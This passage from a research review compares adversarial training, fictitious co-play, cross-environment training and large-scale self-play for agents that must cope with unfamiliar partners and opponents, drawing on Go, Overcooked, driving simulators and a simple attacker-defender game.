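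Compute also limits the number of rounds. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 used to train the defences, so a more efficient way to find attacks would allow many more rounds. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of compute. The later attacks on its main networks give little sign of this. Adapting an existing ring attack took about 1,155 additional GPU-days for the May 2023 network, 1,098 for December 2023 and 293 for May 2024. These figures come from different training schedules and led to different win rates, so they don't prove that attacks became easier, but they don't show a steep rise in the compute needed.

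The fourth explanation, poor generalisation, has the most direct support in Go. KataGo trained on many examples of ring attacks and still misjudged new ones that amateurs can handle with a single idea. Neither more search nor a different type of network removed the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. If they are right, training on more examples fixes individual cases but not the underlying mistake. Nobody has yet distinguished this explanation from a lack of compute, since a much larger collection of attacks might eventually teach the network the general rule.

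### Attack cost as a kind of robustness

A defence may still be worth having if it makes attacks require more resources. Czempin and Gleave argue that a defender can often limit how many games an attacker plays, for example by offering the agent only through a rate-limited online service. Many attackers also have far less compute than the defender. Doubling the resources an attack requires could stop some of them, even if it would not stop a government. Population training also gives a defender a good use for spare compute, whereas further self-play may achieve nothing once the agent has stopped improving.

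In Go, *Beyond the Board* reports that the new attacks took more training than attacks on undefended KataGo, but its detailed results are more mixed. After the nine rounds of defence, one separately trained adversary won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary had needed to beat undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4% after 1,401 GPU-days, by which point its progress had stalled. The defence made attacks much harder only when KataGo also searched deeply, which requires more computation for every move.

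The compute needed to train an adversary also overstates the protection if attackers can share what they find. An attacker can start from somebody else's adversary, as Tseng and colleagues did against the May 2024 network. In Go, an attacker may not need a computer, because a human expert reproduced several of the attacks on the defended networks by hand.

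## Performance with held-out agents compared with simpler training

Most agents will meet ordinary unfamiliar partners and opponents, not adversaries trained solely to beat them, and simpler training might prepare them just as well. The cleanest test is to change only how the generator chooses co-players. Such tests have had mixed results. In GOAT's human study, adversarial choice measurably raised the score in only one of two kitchens, and UPD gained little from selecting its partners. Comparisons between whole methods are more common but harder to interpret, because the methods differ in several ways.

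### A benchmark with equal training budgets

The most carefully controlled comparison for cooperative games is in *JaxAHT*, which runs seven methods in one code base. They differ in how much their partners have to do with the learner's weaknesses:

| how the method obtains partners | methods |
|---|---|
| trains new partners to exploit the current learner | ROTATE |
| gives more weight to stored policies that cooperate badly | COLE |
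| trains partners that cooperate badly with each other | BRDiv, LBRDiv, CoMeDi |
| uses no adversarial objective | fictitious co-play, TrajeDi |

The five tasks are a food-gathering game on a small and a large grid, the Overcooked kitchens Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and a small version of Hanabi. Every method had 195 million training steps in total, or 390 million in Coordination Ring, where learning is slower. Methods that first build a population of partners used 165 million of the 195 million steps to train the partners and the rest to train the learner.

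The researchers tried 140 combinations of settings for each method and task, except for fictitious co-play, where they tried all 90 available. They picked the best combination using a separate group of validation partners, then trained five learners with it. The scores are normalised returns, averaged over the test partners.

No method was best on every task, but ROTATE, CoMeDi and fictitious co-play were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one. COLE was often the weakest. The paper plots the scores with 95% confidence intervals but does not list the margins. It calls fictitious co-play and TrajeDi "surprisingly competitive", because researchers had developed adversarial diversity to overcome the limitations of those two methods.

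This result is less favourable to ROTATE than the original one. Wang and colleagues had reported that ROTATE had the highest average on five of six tasks. On the three of those tasks that also appear in the benchmark, its average was higher than that of fictitious co-play by 15% in food gathering, 36% in Cramped Room and 48% in Coordination Ring. Caroline Wang is first author of the ROTATE paper and corresponding author of *JaxAHT*, so a bias against ROTATE is unlikely.

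According to the benchmark paper, the results may differ because earlier studies controlled computation less strictly. Tuning alone could account for a large difference, because the same method's scores in Cramped Room varied widely with its settings. The test partners had also changed.

The methods that finish training their partner population before training the learner did notably worse on the large food-gathering grid than on the small one, while ROTATE, COLE and TrajeDi did about equally well on both. This favours ROTATE's general design, but TrajeDi has no adversarial objective, so the advantage may come from training the partners and the learner together.

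The learner's design also mattered. With the same training partners, a learner called MeLIBA, which builds a compact description of its current partner, clearly outscored a plain PPO learner in both kitchens but did much worse than PPO in the small Hanabi game. The researchers suggest that modelling a partner helps when the task has distinct roles, such as fetching onions and delivering dishes.

The benchmark can't isolate the effect of adversarial generation. ROTATE differs from fictitious co-play in its objective, its training schedule and its partners' skill levels, and the benchmark has no version of ROTATE with only the adversarial objective removed. It also omits PAIRED and partners that simply minimise the learner's return.

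### Different seeds and old checkpoints

Fictitious co-play is much simpler than the adversarial methods. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced it in three steps:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random seed.
2. Save every agent three times: before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end.
3. Freeze the resulting 96 partners and train the learner with partners drawn from them at random.

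Agents trained from different seeds learn different conventions, such as which way to walk round a counter. The checkpoints add partners of different skill without extra training.

The earlier checkpoints were essential. The table shows average soup deliveries per game across five kitchens for the full method and for two versions without those checkpoints.

| test partner | full method | final agents only | final agents only, with varied networks |
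|---|---|---|---|
| imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| skilled self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Varying the size and memory of the partners' networks helped only when the checkpoints were left out. Adding this variation to the full method did not improve results, giving 9.9, 11.1 and 8.4 deliveries.

Old checkpoints seemed to waste training time in Patwa's card game, probably because a weak opponent only makes a competitive game easier. They may be more useful in cooperative games, where a weak partner leaves the learner with more of the work. An agent trained only with expert partners may wait for help that a weak partner doesn't give.

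Strouse and colleagues also recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent scored higher than teams with agents trained through self-play, together in a population, or with an imitation of human play. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others.

None of those comparison agents had trained with adversarially generated partners. The ROTATE paper and *JaxAHT* later made the direct comparisons, but their results differ on how well fictitious co-play performs. Strouse and colleagues warned that fictitious co-play might need an unrealistically large population to cover enough strategies in more complex games.

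### Many environments and a single partner

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varies the environment instead of the partner. The learner trains only with a copy of itself, but each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated layout.

The first demonstration of this uses a game where two agents earn points by standing on different green squares. If the squares never move, a pair trained by self-play may settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner from a pair that settled on the opposite. If the squares and starting positions change every episode, no fixed directions work, so the agents have to learn a rule that depends on the positions of the squares and both agents. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with partners from other training runs on a layout they had never seen, where an agent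 that adapted perfectly would have scored 0.955.

The Overcooked version draws from about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. The comparison methods were ordinary self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T. Each method's agents trained for three billion steps, which takes around five hours on one GPU at the simulator's top speed.

Jha and colleagues excluded the five classic kitchens from their method's training, then tested all the agents in them. Their method had the highest average cross-play score, even though the other methods' agents had trained in these kitchens. Each pair combined agents from different runs of the same method. This is the mildest kind of test, because all the runs may have settled on the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. The researchers therefore also paired agents from different methods. They used these scores to simulate a population in which better-scoring methods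 spread, and the population moved towards their method or a version of it fine-tuned for a single kitchen.

Fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero in 100 new kitchens, but each of these agents had trained in only one kitchen, so the result is not evidence against training with varied partners. A fairer test would train them in many kitchens too. Fine-tuning the new method for one kitchen also lowered its score in the 100 new ones.

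In a study with 80 people and two of the classic kitchens, the new method scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T. People still rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating than the alternatives, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it gives way so readily that the score drops when its human partner plays badly.

The experiments show that, at least in this game, an agent can learn to work with unfamiliar partners without training alongside a varied set of partners. They did not include an adversarial generator, so they don't show whether one would do better or whether it would help when combined with varied environments.

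### Self-play on a very large scale

Self-play often fails with unfamiliar partners in small cooperative games, but it has worked well in simulated driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy entirely by self-play over 1.6 billion km. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors.

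The policy beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks. It also outperformed them in recorded real-world scenarios among human drivers, although it had never trained on human data. In simulation, it drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents.

Driving may suit self-play better than Overcooked does. Road layouts, lanes and the need to avoid collisions rule out many arbitrary conventions, so separately trained drivers are less likely to learn incompatible ones. *TerraZero* (2026) describes Gigaflow as combining self-play with randomised simulation settings, though its maps were synthetic and its vehicles all handled alike. Gigaflow's result therefore does not show that self-play alone was enough.

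Later work has had more mixed results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies built on Gigaflow's ideas but trained only on a map of Tartu, in Estonia. They negotiated intersections without collisions in the researchers' own test scenarios but did worse than Gigaflow on standard benchmarks. One likely reason is that they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Self-play encourages this because a policy that usually gives way is trained among copies of itself that do the same.

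*DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play, in which the learner's policy also controlled up to ten other vehicles, with training in which it controlled only one car. The self-play versions averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 points over six evaluations. Their scores were similar to the single-car version's and not consistently higher, even though they had trained for twice as many updates.

Self-play drivers can also develop habits that human drivers don't have. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this as one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads, and rewards its drivers for behaving the way a model of human driving predicts.

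There seems to be no direct comparison between self-play at Gigaflow's scale and adversarially generated traffic. The nearest work is a form of self-play in which a teacher proposes difficult but solvable scenarios. *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) credits this method with making drivers more robust in rare situations.

### The cost of preparing for the worst

Adversarial training can also make an agent worse against easier opponents. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) studied this in a game simple enough that the best strategy is known exactly.

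An attacker has pieces on a board with levels 0 to $K$ and wins if one reaches level $K$. Each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level. If $n_i$ is the number of pieces on level $i$, the threat they pose is

$$\phi = \sum_{i=0}^{K} n_i\, 2^{-(K-i)}$$

A piece one level below the top counts as a half, and a piece two levels below as a quarter.

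If $\phi$ starts below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the set with the larger threat. The surviving set has at most half of the total threat. Moving its pieces up a level doubles their threat, so the total never rises above its starting value. A piece on level $K$ would have a threat of 1 by itself, so no piece can reach that level.

Raghu and colleagues trained defenders from a starting threat of 0.95 against the optimal attacker, which splits the threat as evenly as possible. The defenders did well against that attacker but much worse against one that divides the pieces unevenly, even though the uneven attacker is easier to beat in theory.

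This is probably because a perfectly even split gives the defender nothing to learn. With two sets of 0.475, the threat next turn is 0.95 again whichever set the defender destroys. (Real splits are not always perfectly even, because the attacker can't divide a piece.) An uneven attacker might offer sets of 0.19 and 0.76. Destroying the larger one reduces the next threat to 0.38, but destroying the smaller one raises it to 1.52, which is enough for a perfect attacker to win. The right choice is easy for a defender that can compare the sets, but this one has had little practice at comparing them. Some trained defenders even destroyed an empty set and spared one that contained a piece.

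Averaged over eight runs, a defender trained against a learning attacker did noticeably better against the uneven attacker, whose strategy it had never met in training. The learning attacker was far from perfect, and in one setting it lost from a starting threat of 1.1, where the best attacker always wins. Its mistakes and changes of strategy presumably gave the defender a wider range of choices to practise.

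Raghu and colleagues also trained one network to play both sides. As a defender, it did markedly better than defenders trained against a hand-written mixture of the even and uneven attackers, including in tests against that same mixture. The researchers used their knowledge of the best strategy to design how the network divides the pieces, which helped its performance.

In this game, defenders trained from higher starting threats, which leave less room for error, generalised better than those trained from lower ones, so difficulty itself was not the problem. Training against an opponent did hurt generalisation when the defender's decisions hardly affected the outcome. Partners that always sabotage the task have the same effect, which may explain why training with return-minimising partners worked so badly in the ROTATE paper's food-gathering game.

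Other results do not show that adversarial training generally makes agents perform worse. Pinto and colleagues' robots lost almost no performance under normal conditions, and in Overcooked, Villin and colleagues' maximin learner scored higher on average than one trained on a uniform mixture. In both cases, the designers had limited what the adversary could do. Training with return-minimising partners also produced the best learner in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can work alone.

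### What held-out tests can miss

A method's measured performance with unseen agents depends partly on which agents are in the test set. The test partners in *JaxAHT* include agents trained by ordinary self-play, BRDiv, LBRDiv and CoMeDi. Fictitious co-play trains with self-play agents, so some of its test partners closely resemble its training partners. BRDiv, LBRDiv and CoMeDi have a similar advantage. ROTATE's place among the top three is more impressive because the test set contains no partners from its generator.

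The same problem affects the original papers. Wang and colleagues found that fictitious co-play did especially well with the self-play agents in their test set. CoMeDi's results with those agents also explain why it nearly tied with ROTATE in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Strouse and colleagues used three test groups, two of which were new seeds of agents much like the training partners. The results with the third group, which imitated human play, are better evidence of transfer.

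Held-out partners can differ even less from the training partners. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained an Overcooked agent with partners that differed in how quickly they did two jobs. The agent could tell its partner which job to do. It worked better with new partners than an agent trained with only one partner, and its memory came to encode how fast its current partner was at each job. But the new partners differed from the old ones only in speed. The waiting time between a partner's actions was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in testing. Four of the 25 possible test combinations could also occur in training.

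Most test sets are also small. ROTATE used 9 to 13 partners per task, after removing candidates that added no variety. Several partners may still present the same challenge. In *JaxAHT*, an agent trained with one partner sometimes worked well with others, especially those trained by the same method as the first.

Confidence intervals don't capture this problem when they come from resampling the training runs with the test partners fixed, as in the ROTATE paper. A narrow interval then means that new runs would probably get similar scores with the same partners, but the learner's score could still differ with ten other partners. The difference can be large. The maximin learner of Villin and colleagues, for example, had a much lower worst-case return with new partners from the same procedure.

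As in Melting Pot, averages can hide a complete failure. A learner that scores 0.8 with nine partners and 0 with a tenth averages 0.72, which ranks it above one that scores 0.7 with all ten. The second learner is usually the safer choice for an agent that must work with anyone. The main results in *JaxAHT* are averages, while the ROTATE paper also reports scores with the worst partner.

Some layouts, such as Asymmetric Advantages, hardly test coordination. *JaxAHT* leaves out this layout and Forced Coordination because an earlier evaluation found that neither separates good methods from bad ones very well. Leaving them out makes the benchmark more sensitive but also removes the layout where return-minimising partners had worked best.

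### New partners and new kitchens together

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these choices matter. It tested agents that are meant to adapt during play. In-context reinforcement learning trains a network on long records of experience. The trained network should then improve by reading its own recent history, without any change to its weights.

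The game was a harder version of Overcooked, in which players see only part of the kitchen, recipes change, and wrong deliveries lose points. The training data came from 80 partners produced by fictitious co-play, BRDiv, LBRDiv and CoMeDi. The main test partners were all hand-written programs, so none came from the same methods as the training partners. They fell into four families, ranging from programs that achieve little alone to ones that can run the kitchen by themselves.

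The table compares the two main methods, Algorithm Distillation (AD) and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), with an agent that moves at random. AD learns from records of agents that gradually improve, and DPT learns to predict the best action from past play. Each figure averages the published returns over six familiar kitchens or two new ones.

| partner | AD, familiar | DPT, familiar | random, familiar | AD, new | DPT, new | random, new |
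|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| achieves little alone | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| keeps to its own area | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| follows a fixed sequence | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| self-sufficient | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 | 10.9 | 21.2 | 28.3 |
| **average** | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

In the familiar kitchens, the trained agents scored hardly better than an agent moving at random. In one kitchen, AD and DPT both averaged 12.5 and the random agent 12.4. The paper's text reports a clear lead for DPT, but its tables don't support this. Most of the average score came from the self-sufficient partners, which score well even if their teammate moves aimlessly, so the trained agents' scores alone could easily be mistaken for evidence of cooperation.

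When the kitchens were also new, the random agent had the highest average score. In one of them, the self-sufficient partners scored 17.9 with a random agent, but 3.3 with AD and 2.3 with DPT. The trained agents had apparently learned routines that interfered with their partners. Because the two sets of kitchens differ in difficulty, comparing each method with the random agent is more informative than comparing its scores across the two sets.

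The agents also failed to improve over 100 episodes with the same partner. Larger networks and longer histories helped only a little, and showing the agents their partner's actions had inconsistent effects. A third method, which trained agents to maximise return instead of to predict actions, averaged 8.3 in familiar kitchens and 3.4 in new ones.

Jing and colleagues did not train any agent with adversarially generated partners, so the failure isn't evidence against such training. It does show that a varied population is not enough for every kind of learner. Jha and colleagues' agents coped with new partners in new kitchens, but they had practised in a vast number of kitchens and played an easier version of the game.

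No study has trained ROTATE, fictitious co-play and cross-environment self-play on the same large set of kitchens and tested them with the same unseen partners. The closest evidence is from the extension of UPD that selects partners and kitchens in pairs, which did better in held-out kitchens than training on random pairs.
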